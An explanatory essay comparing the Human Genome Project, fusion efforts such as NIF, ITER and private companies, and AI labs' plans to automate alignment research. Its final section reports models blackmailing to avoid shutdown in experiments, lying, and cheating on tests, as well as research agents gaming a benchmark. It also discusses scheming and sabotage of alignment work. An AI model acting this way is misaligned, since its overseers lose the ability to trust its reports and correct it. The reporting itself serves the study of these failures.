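By 1991 people doubted that the project could make a sufficiently detailed genetic map, which orders landmarks by how often parents pass them on together. Then researchers found a more convenient kind of landmark, short repeated stretches of DNA that vary from person to person, and largely abandoned the old kind. They beat the goal in 1994. Maps of physical distance were harder to make. Scientists copied large pieces of human DNA inside yeast cells, but some pieces lost parts and others joined up with DNA from elsewhere in the genome.

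Meanwhile, other teams practised on smaller genomes. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 5 million bases and the fruit fly about 123 million. The project also paid for sequencing the roundworm and for part of the work on yeast. Biologists use all four in experiments, so their sequences would have been useful even if the human genome had stayed too expensive to sequence.

The project simultaneously funded many ways of reading DNA. *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (Schloss) lists attempts to read it by using microscopes that probe individual molecules, by weighing DNA fragments, and by pulling a strand through a tiny pore. NIH staff expected many of these grants to fail, so they usually awarded three years of funding instead of the customary five, which let them redirect the money sooner.

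In 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, whose laboratories were sequencing the roundworm, proposed starting to sequence human DNA in earnest, two or three years earlier than NIH had planned. NIH compromised by paying for pilot projects to test whether laboratories could raise output and cut costs. By the end of the pilots' second year, scientists had deposited about 23 million bases of finished sequence in the public database, less than 1 per cent of the genome. Costs were also falling more slowly than planned. The Department of Energy's sequencing institute was still aiming for $0.50 a base in 1999.

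Spending followed the same pattern. The United States spent just over half of its project money in the last five years, 1999 to 2003, according to the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *human genome project budget*.

### What made sequencing cheaper

Nearly all of the sequence came from a method that Frederick Sanger and his colleagues had published in 1977. A chemist makes many copies of a DNA fragment, with an ingredient that stops the copying at random points. The chemist then sorts the copies by length and identifies the last base of each to get the sequence. At first, chemists used radioactive labels and could read only about 100 bases at a time, according to *Why sequence the genome of every species?*.

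Fluorescent dyes gave each of the four bases its own colour, so a machine could read all four together. Later machines sorted the fragments in thin tubes (capillaries) instead of slabs of gel and could run day and night. Better enzymes gave cleaner results. Robots took over much of the preparation, and software identified the bases and joined the overlapping fragments. Even with these improvements, it was hard to read more than about 1,000 bases at a time.

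Some of the progress came from better factory management. Scientists from several genome centres visited a Motorola mobile phone plant to see how an assembly line worked, and learned to check quality at each of 30 or 40 steps. One of them, Richard Myers, recalled that combining production with development was difficult because changing one step could disrupt the whole line.

Schloss calls the innovations that directly helped the project "evolutionary". The more radical methods mostly matured after it ended. The planners had backed many sequencing methods, and the project was completed using an improved version of the oldest one.

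The new capillary sequencers also arrived late, in 1999, and worked poorly for the first few months. But by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second. At that speed they could cover the genome once in 35 days. Covering it seven times, to allow for errors and gaps, would take about eight months.

### Celera and the shotgun dispute

In May 1998 Craig Venter and executives from the company that made the new capillary machines announced that they would sequence the human genome faster and much more cheaply than the public project. Their company, Celera Genomics, planned to finish by 2001 and sell access to the data, whereas the public project had promised since 1996 to release new sequence within 24 hours.

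The two sides also disagreed about method. The public scientists cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases, worked out where each belonged, and then broke the pieces into fragments short enough to read. Celera proposed whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which skips this mapping step, shreds the whole genome at once and uses computers to fit the fragments together by their overlaps. The method had an early success in 1995 with the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, as *The Bermuda Triangle* recounts, but the human genome is far larger and much more repetitive.

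Missing a base by bad luck was not the main worry. If fragments fall at random and cover each base *c* times on average, then

share of bases missed = *e*^(−*c*)

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand) gives sevenfold coverage for the first human assemblies. That would leave out 0.09 per cent of the genome, or about 2.7 million bases. Repeats were a bigger problem. When a repeated sequence is longer than a fragment, nobody can tell which copy the fragment came from. The public project reduced this problem by assembling each piece separately, with each piece about a twenty-thousandth of the genome.

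In the summer of 1998 the public centres compared both strategies in trials and concluded that a rough draft would be useful and could be ready much sooner, as long as they still finished the sequence properly afterwards. That October they promised a draft by 2001 and a finished sequence by 2003, two years earlier than planned. In February 1999, with less than 15 per cent of the genome done, Francis Collins of NHGRI proposed bringing the draft forward to spring 2000. Output would have to rise tenfold within months, and earlier attempts to more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed.

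Both sides announced drafts on 26 June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public draft covered about 90 per cent of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. According to NHGRI, producing it took 15 months and about $300 million, and finishing the sequence cost another $150 million.

Issues in Science and Technology concludes that both strategies worked. That is slightly generous to Celera, which added the free public data to its own, so its draft was not a clean test of sequencing without maps. But the idea was sound, and by 2002 shotgun sequencing without maps was becoming the preferred approach for other species.

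Accounts differ on how much the competition from Celera mattered. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* credits Celera with ending years of slow progress, while Guyer and colleagues, who managed the work at NIH, regard the race as largely a media creation. Five months after Celera's announcement, the public project brought its deadline forward, which suggests that Celera made a difference. But leaders of the largest public centres had been asking to go faster since the mid-1990s, and both sides could buy the new machines. Without Celera, the public project would probably have finished later but still by its original date of 2005.

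### What "complete" left out

The public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003. The published version had 2.85 billion bases, 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 bases. The American share of the whole project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, which was below budget, or $3.8 billion without adjusting for inflation. The human sequence itself accounted for between $500 million and $1 billion of the worldwide cost.

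The sequence was complete by the project's own definition. The goal was to finish 95 per cent of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes, and the centres finished about 98 per cent of it. They left out long, repetitive stretches, including much of the DNA around the centromeres, where a chromosome's two copies are joined before a cell divides. The centres could not grow some of this DNA in bacteria, and the rest produced fragments that were too similar to put in order. In 2016 *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* still described these regions as the hardest part of the field.

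About 8 per cent of the genome remained unread until 2022, when the international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a sequence without gaps. The group used two newer technologies. One read stretches of about 20,000 bases very accurately, and the other pulled DNA through a pore and could read more than 100,000 bases at a time, though with more errors. Reads this long can span many repeats and reach the distinctive DNA on either side. NIH began funding the pore method in 1995 and later gave grants to the company that developed the more accurate method. The group also made assembly easier by using an unusual cell line with two nearly identical sets of chromosomes. The cells had no Y chromosome, so the Y sequence followed in 2023.

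The project therefore lowered the price of sequencing in time to meet its own goal, but sequencing the entire human genome took almost two decades longer. The delay mattered little to most researchers because the missing regions contain few of the known genes.

### The medical promises

The 1990 plan said that the project would help doctors understand "and eventually treat" many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases, as well as common illnesses in which genes play a part. It gave no dates. Politicians were less careful. When President Clinton announced the draft genome sequences in 2000, he predicted a revolution in the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases.

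The project improved the understanding of disease before it improved health. With the 1994 map, researchers had a better than 99 per cent chance of tracing a gene to within 0.2 per cent of the genome, which made it much easier to find the cause of a disease that runs in families. The causes of common illnesses were harder to find because they involve many genes with small effects. Researchers have linked more than 70,000 genetic variants to diseases and other traits, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that most of these findings are still poorly understood. They also say that most of the health benefits came only years after the project ended.

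One reason is that doctors needed to sequence individual patients, and 2003 prices were still far too high for that. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* puts the cost of one genome at $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a thirteenfold drop in six years. New kinds of sequencing machines then cut the cost to under $8,000 by October 2011, a drop of more than 900-fold in four years. By 2022 it was about $500.

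Treatments took longer still. In late 2023, 20 years after the sequence, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease. This is the sort of benefit the planners had in mind. Casgevy turns down a gene whose role researchers identified by comparing the DNA of many people, a kind of study the project made practical.

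## Fusion: late ignition, and power plants that must make their own fuel

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the Sun does. In the 1990s the United States committed to a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), because computer models predicted that it could make a pellet of fusion fuel heat itself. NIF achieved this ten years late. Governments and private companies are now working towards fusion power plants. Most of these plants will have to make their own fuel, and nobody has yet built the part that would do this.

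### Deuterium, tritium and ignition

The easiest fusion reaction to start uses two heavy forms of hydrogen:

deuterium + tritium → helium + neutron + 17.6 MeV

(An MeV is a unit of energy that physicists use for single particles.) The neutron carries four-fifths of the energy and the helium nucleus the rest. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, and hardly exists in nature.

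Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only if the fuel is extremely hot and dense enough, and stays together long enough. At around 100 million degrees, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Fusion produces neutrons, which mostly escape, and helium nuclei, which can pass their energy to the fuel around them. In physics, ignition is the point at which this self-heating exceeds the energy losses. NIF's official goal was easier to measure. It was to get more fusion energy out of the pellet than the laser delivered.

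There are two main ways to hold the fuel together. In inertial confinement, a laser or another driver crushes a pellet so fast that it burns before it can fly apart. In magnetic confinement, magnets hold a much thinner plasma for seconds or minutes, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Kim Budil directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF. In *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a recorded Council on Foreign Relations event, Budil called the first approach "hot and fast" and the second "low and slow".

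### A schedule built on simulations

Livermore's first estimate of the laser energy needed for ignition was much too low. In the 1960s the physicist John Nuckolls calculated by hand, using a one-dimensional model, that it would take about 1,000 joules. Ignition eventually took two million joules. The model treated the fuel pellet as perfectly round throughout the implosion, but real pellets did not stay that round.

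NIF's 192 laser beams enter a small metal can, usually gold, and heat its walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the outside of a capsule about two millimetres wide, and the recoil drives the rest inwards onto the fuel.

Construction of NIF began in 1997. That year the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* named two main scientific uncertainties. The laser light might interact with the plasma inside the can, making the X-rays weaker and less even. Small flaws in the collapsing capsule might also grow and limit the compression. Livermore had studied both with an earlier laser, Nova, but NIF would have several dozen times Nova's energy, so Nova was not a representative test.

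When NIF opened in 2009, George Miller, then Livermore's director, said, "I think we'll get ignition relatively shortly after we turn the facility on." Officials promised ignition by September 2012, although outside reviewers had warned of substantial scientific challenges. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, much of the officials' confidence came from simulations, each with more than a million lines of code.

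This was a fairly safe bet in one respect. Failure would embarrass Livermore but would not close NIF, because NIF had another purpose. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and NIF was meant to help scientists check their weapon models without explosions. In 2010 GAO reported that officials believed missing the 2012 date would not immediately affect that work, though the consequences would become more serious over time.

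### The campaign of 2009 to 2012

The laser was ready in 2009, but almost none of the measuring equipment was. Installing and testing that equipment took about half of the three-year campaign, according to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*. The first shot at a capsule with a layer of frozen fuel came on 29 September 2010, two years before the campaign ended.

Ten months before the deadline, the best shots had produced only 20 per cent of the energy the models predicted, even after scientists adjusted the models to fit earlier results. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* adds that an overall score for implosion quality had risen fivefold since June but was still a tenth of what ignition required.

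The laser worked well. A Department of Energy review in July 2012 noted that it had delivered 1.86 megajoules, slightly more than its design energy. But the campaign ended that September without ignition. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that compression reached about half the forecast level and that neutron yields were 3 to 10 times too low. These figures understate how far the experiments were from ignition, because yield climbs steeply near that point. The best shots produced roughly 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, about a seven-hundredth of the laser energy.

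Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* includes an explanation from Deeney, an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which pays for NIF. Deeney explains that the campaign's schedule had assumed the computer codes were a good guide, and that NIF would have ignited if they had been accurate.

### Why the models misled

The capsule had to shrink to about a thirty-fifth of its original radius, which magnifies any unevenness. Suppose one side moves inwards faster than the average by a fraction δ. When the radius has shrunk by a factor *C*, the resulting bulge or dent, as a share of the final radius, is about

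δ × (*C* − 1)

With *C* at 35, a 1 per cent difference in speed leaves the fuel 34 per cent out of shape. A lopsided implosion wastes energy because some of the fuel is still moving sideways when its motion should have turned into heat. The American Nuclear Society's *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* reports that no more than a third of the expected energy reached the hot spot, the centre of the fuel where burning should begin.

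The second problem was mixing. As the capsule collapsed, small bumps on its surfaces grew and carried plastic into the fuel. Carbon in the plastic then cooled the hot spot by radiating heat away. Slides by Callahan (2013) show that the gentler shots of 2010 and 2011 had moved steadily towards the goal. In 2012 the team drove the capsules harder to get more compression, and plastic mixed into the hot spot. The models had predicted this mixing only for shells thinner than the ones that failed.

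By the end, the team had reached 80 to 90 per cent of most of its target values, but never all in the same shot. The models had also overestimated how hard the X-rays pushed the capsule. The National Research Council had picked out these same two areas in 1997, but the models were wrong about how much they mattered, and nobody could check until NIF was running. Even then it took time to see what was happening, because Callahan's team had only just begun to take X-ray pictures of the fuel layer's shape in flight.

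### Ten more years

In February 2013, a National Research Council panel wrote that finding and correcting the problem would probably take well over a year (Laser Focus World, *NRC panel offers strategy for inertial fusion*), but it took nearly ten years.

The first improvement came from "high-foot" shots, in which the laser pulse starts more strongly. This helps keep the bumps small but makes the fuel harder to compress. These shots matched the simulations better than earlier ones had, though Edwards (2014) noted that the implosions were still lopsided.

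Progress then slowed so much that NNSA questioned in May 2016 whether NIF could ignite at all in its existing form, rather than when it would, according to AIP (the American Institute of Physics). Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* quotes the same review's statement that the models "are not capturing the necessary physics".

Over the next few years the team replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones, made them larger, and redesigned the can to keep the X-rays more even. In August 2021 the yield jumped to 1.35 megajoules in one shot, but several attempts to repeat it fell well short, partly because tiny flaws in each capsule now made a large difference. The team raised the laser energy by about 8 per cent and thickened the capsule. The first shot with this design, in September 2022, yielded only about 1.2 megajoules because the implosion was lopsided. The team rebalanced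 the beams, and on 5 December 2022 NIF produced more fusion energy than its laser had delivered.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.20 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The 2016 review now looks too pessimistic. However, NNSA had asked about the facility "in its current configuration", and the successful shots used different capsules and a more energetic laser pulse.

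None of these shots produced net energy for the facility as a whole. NIF takes roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to fire its laser once. The 2022 shot returned about 1 per cent of that and the 2025 shot about 3 per cent, before any loss in turning heat into electricity. Newer lasers waste much less energy, but a power plant would also have to hit about ten pellets a second continuously, while NIF fires a few hundred shots of all kinds in a year.

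### The tritium sum

A laser plant and a tokamak that burn deuterium and tritium would face the same fuel problem. Each reaction releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, and uses up one tritium nucleus, which weighs 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. One gigawatt of fusion power for a year is 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, which takes 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions. The tritium burned is therefore

1.12 × 10²⁸ × 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kg ≈ 56 kg

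A plant that sends a gigawatt of electricity to the grid needs perhaps 2.5 gigawatts of fusion power, so it would burn about 140 kilograms of tritium a year.

The world's civilian stock of tritium is around 25 to 30 kilograms. Nearly all of it is a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors, mostly in Canada, from which operators recover at most a couple of kilograms a year. A single fusion power plant would burn 25 kilograms in about two months. The stock also loses 5.5 per cent a year to radioactive decay. Governments hold more tritium, but they need it for nuclear weapons.

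So the plant has to breed its own. The neutrons that fly out of the plasma would hit a surrounding layer of lithium, the blanket, and turn some of it into tritium:

neutron + lithium-6 → helium + tritium

The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei the blanket makes for each one the plasma burns. Each fusion reaction supplies one neutron, and each lithium-6 reaction uses one, so the ratio would be 1 if every neutron reacted with lithium-6. But steel absorbs some neutrons, and others escape through the openings for heating and exhaust. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by a fast one.

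A ratio of exactly 1 is also too low, because tritium decays while it waits. If a plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power has *S* kilograms in store and a breeding ratio of *R*, then each year the store changes by about

56 × (*R* − 1) − 0.056 × *S*

Suppose the plant needs a store of 10 kilograms of tritium. At a breeding ratio of 1.01, the blanket's surplus only replaces what decays. At 1.05, the plant can save enough in about five years to start a second plant like it. At 0.95, the store runs out in a little over three years.

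The formula leaves out leaks, which may be the harder problem. A plasma burns only a small share of its fuel before the rest drifts out, and the plant must collect, clean and reinject the remainder. If 2 per cent burns on each pass, the plant must inject 50 kilograms of tritium for every kilogram burned. Losing a thousandth of that flow in pipes and walls would waste 50 grams per kilogram burned, which is the entire surplus of a plant with a breeding ratio of 1.05.

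The nuclear physics is well established. The United States already makes tritium for weapons by putting lithium rods in a fission reactor in Tennessee, and researchers have made small amounts by placing blanket samples in front of neutron sources. But nobody has run a blanket that surrounds a plasma, carries away its heat, survives the neutrons and releases tritium quickly enough. A representative test needs intense fusion neutrons over a large area for a long time, and the only practical source is a fusion reactor, which itself needs tritium.

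### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. Its members signed the agreement in 2006, and construction began in 2010. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity, and according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run.

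ITER's members could commit to it without a breeding blanket because it will burn so little tritium. By the same arithmetic as before, a full 400-second pulse uses about a third of a gram, which ITER can buy. Most of the inner wall will be plain shielding, but a few small modules, covering a few of its roughly 600 square metres, will test different ways of breeding tritium. ITER can therefore pursue its own target of 500 megawatts without solving breeding. Breeding is still critical to the larger purpose of showing that fusion can supply energy on a large scale, which ITER will do only in part.

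The wall material also changed long after construction began. The design called for beryllium, a light metal that does little harm if some of it gets into the plasma. But beryllium is toxic, which complicates the safety case, and it wears away quickly. ITER's managers began to rework the plan in 2023 and chose tungsten instead. Tungsten is much tougher, but even a trace of it in the plasma radiates a lot of heat away. *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline*, by Pitts, Pshenov and colleagues, describes a temporary wall for the first campaign, so that the operators can learn how the plasma behaves before they fit the final one. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, describes modelling and work with other tokamaks to support the change.

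ITER's *Press conference* quotes the director-general's reason for switching the wall from beryllium to tungsten: "You will not find a fusion reactor project that plans ..." This is a good argument for tungsten, but it also means that for more than a decade ITER was working towards a beryllium wall from which power-plant designers would have learned rather little.

The current schedule dates from ITER (2024):

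| Milestone | Previous plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The length of ITER's delay depends on the milestone. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* measures it by first operation, which had already slipped from 2018. ITER's managers point out that the machine will be more complete when it starts in 2034 than it would have been in 2025, and that the later milestones slip by only three or four years. The last row matters most for tritium, because the test modules will not be exposed to neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion inside ITER until 2039, and by then half of the tritium that exists today will have decayed.

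Construction has gone well since 2024. The last large component arrived in October 2026. On 25 and 26 November, the crew lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections between two others, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, and the last two sections are due by the second quarter of 2027.

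### Private deadlines

Private companies have promised to be much quicker. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. New superconducting magnets give it a stronger field, so it can be far smaller than ITER. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion of investment, bringing its total to $4 billion.

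In 2021 the company aimed for SPARC to produce more fusion energy than heating energy in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said that SPARC was about 80 per cent complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). It has therefore missed its first target date by at least a year, a modest delay by the field's standards. Shankland (2026) writes on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that only one machine (meaning NIF) has passed this mark so far, and predicts that SPARC will be next. Like NIF, SPARC would still not be a net source of electricity after passing it.

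Helion Energy, in Washington State, set bolder dates. It fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets, and plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma. It expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. It also agreed to supply Microsoft with power in 2028 from a plant called Orion, which would reach at least 50 megawatts after a start-up period.

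*Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that both goals have since become weaker. Polaris now has to demonstrate only "electricity from fusion", which it could do while using more power than it makes. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined, though other fusion companies use the term without much trouble. Orion is to "begin initial operations in 2028". Helion executive Jackie Siebens said that "in no universe" would it reach its full 50 megawatts that year, and that the Microsoft contract requires it to connect to the grid and start operating by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether this requires Orion to deliver any electricity.

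The two companies have different answers to the tritium problem. Commonwealth plans to breed tritium. SPARC has no blanket, but ARC, the power plant planned to follow it in Virginia in the early 2030s, will have a blanket of molten salt containing lithium and beryllium. A liquid blanket needs less steel, so it wastes fewer neutrons, and a 2015 design study for an earlier version of ARC calculated a breeding ratio of about 1.1. The company has also published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). But the blanket won't be tested at full size until the first commercial plant runs.

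That may be less reckless than it sounds. If a plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power bred only 95% of the tritium it burned, it would be short by about 3 kilograms a year. At the usual price of around $30,000 a gram, replacing that would cost about $90 million. Patient investors might cover the loss for one plant, and its engineers could improve the next blanket. Ten such plants could not keep running this way, because their combined shortfall would be about 28 kilograms a year, roughly today's entire civilian stock.

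Helion plans to use a different fuel, deuterium and helium-3, which does not need a lithium blanket. Helium-3 is also very scarce, so Helion plans to make it by fusing deuterium with itself. About half of those reactions produce helium-3 directly, and the rest produce tritium, which decays into helium-3 with a half-life of about 12 years.

Helium-3 fuel must also be far hotter than deuterium and tritium, and hot electrons radiate energy away. Helion therefore relies on keeping the fuel's nuclei much hotter than its electrons. Neuhauser describes a 2026 paper in which the German physicist Karl Lackner found that this temperature difference probably won't last in a power plant. In another paper, the French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not make up its energy losses, though he admits he is on the pessimistic side. Helion replies that it can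 produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool, and that it recovers energy much more efficiently than older estimates allow. A measurement of net electricity from Polaris would largely settle the argument, but Helion has dropped that goal.

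## AI alignment: building capable systems before knowing how to align them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AI systems that can do almost any intellectual work better than people can, and they are counting on AI to help work out how to align them. As with fusion power, nobody knows yet whether this will work.

### The money and the missing method

Companies make a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly by rewarding answers and actions that people or other programs rate highly.

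Post-training works best when the rater can tell good behaviour from bad. Most people would notice if a chatbot lied about their home town. But if a model writes a million lines of code, or a proof that no expert can follow, the rater may reward work that only looks right. The critical subproblem is to align systems whose work people can no longer check.

The companies are still heavily committed. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The companies have also reorganised their research around AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) for every eight hours of human work. As recently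 as June 2026, the agents' total effort was less than the people's. These figures measure effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's.

### From a 2022 plan to a 2028 deadline

In August 2022 OpenAI published a three-part approach to alignment. The company planned to train models on human feedback, train other models to help people judge the results, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. The last part relied on a claim that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. If that is true, a few people could supervise a great deal of alignment research done by models.

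In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to carry this out, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had helped write the 2022 plan. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It aimed first to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

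OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic and kept working on the same plan there.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might fail. The goal covers AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. Also in 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described an automated researcher as a few years away.

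### When would it be safe to hand over?

Leike makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Earlier that year he had been nervous, because new models cheated on programming tests, lied, and in experiments blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Fairly simple changes to the training data then reduced one kind of misbehaviour, harmful acts by models working as agents, to almost zero in Anthropic's tests. Most of this evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one model creates a situation that might lead the model under test to misbehave, and another judges the tested model's behaviour.

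Leike grants that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. But he argues that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they needn't align a superintelligence directly. Human experts could still follow the model's work, and the model could solve the problem if people could eventually have solved it themselves.

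He acknowledges a gap in this plan. Alignment research often involves "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding which ideas deserve attention, and Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising models at hard fuzzy tasks. He hopes models can compensate by trying many ideas and repeating the interesting results. In an informal poll he cites, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. That implies the tools made each person roughly 11 to 33 per cent more productive, which is useful but far from automation.

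A commenter on the essay raised a good objection. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle error and fail to catch it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the plan more systematically in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (from the business phrase "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to go faster. This is a strong argument for trying, but it doesn't show that a company would know when it had succeeded.

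Carlsmith sees three ways that using AI to do alignment research could fail. People may be unable to judge the research. The AI may be scheming, or secretly working against its developers, for example by sabotaging its research or holding back its best ideas. Or the company may not devote enough time, money and computing power to the work.

Some types of alignment research are harder to judge than others. Some research only has to improve a number, which anyone can check. Some is like ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics usually settle disputes eventually. Conceptual work is the hardest to judge, because people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. People could keep supervising throughout, so using an alignment MVP does not have to mean handing the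 research over completely.

Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy. Its paper *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets two main conditions under which a complete handover to AI would be reasonable. The AI must not be scheming, and it must do good work on open-ended, confusing problems where nobody can check the answer. The paper recommends handing over to a model only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable models are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

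The first model would only need to be good enough to make its successors better aligned and wiser, and they would do the same for theirs. Redwood's author is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it would be to achieve. Given a good start, the author thinks the AI would have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. Such models might work 30 times as fast as people, so a month would give each of them two and a half years of thinking time.

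That estimate is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes the hardest part has gone well. The essay mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem. It also calls a rushed handover hugely risky and says buying more time would be much better.

### April 2026: learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early trial of the plan. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The weak model shows the strong one what it thinks are good answers, some of which are wrong. The measure of success is

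performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 70 per cent after learning from the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising published methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a place to run experiments, a slightly different starting hint and access to a shared forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

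The result did not transfer everywhere. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on programming, and the second-best method made programming performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic notes that it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but also that the agents tend to exploit quirks specific to the models and data they work with.

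The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The company had also chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single number to improve.

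### August 2026: ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers a broader set of problems. For each of ten known kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers chose a small, freely available model that showed it and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to train the misbehaviour out. Five agents, working in parallel for up to 48 hours, read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods and saw each other's scores. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

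For each standard test, or benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined the results of three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is low if any one result is low. If a method closed 80, 80 and 5 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 55 per cent but the geometric mean only 32 per cent, so the agents couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

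| Failure | Gap closed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
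| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

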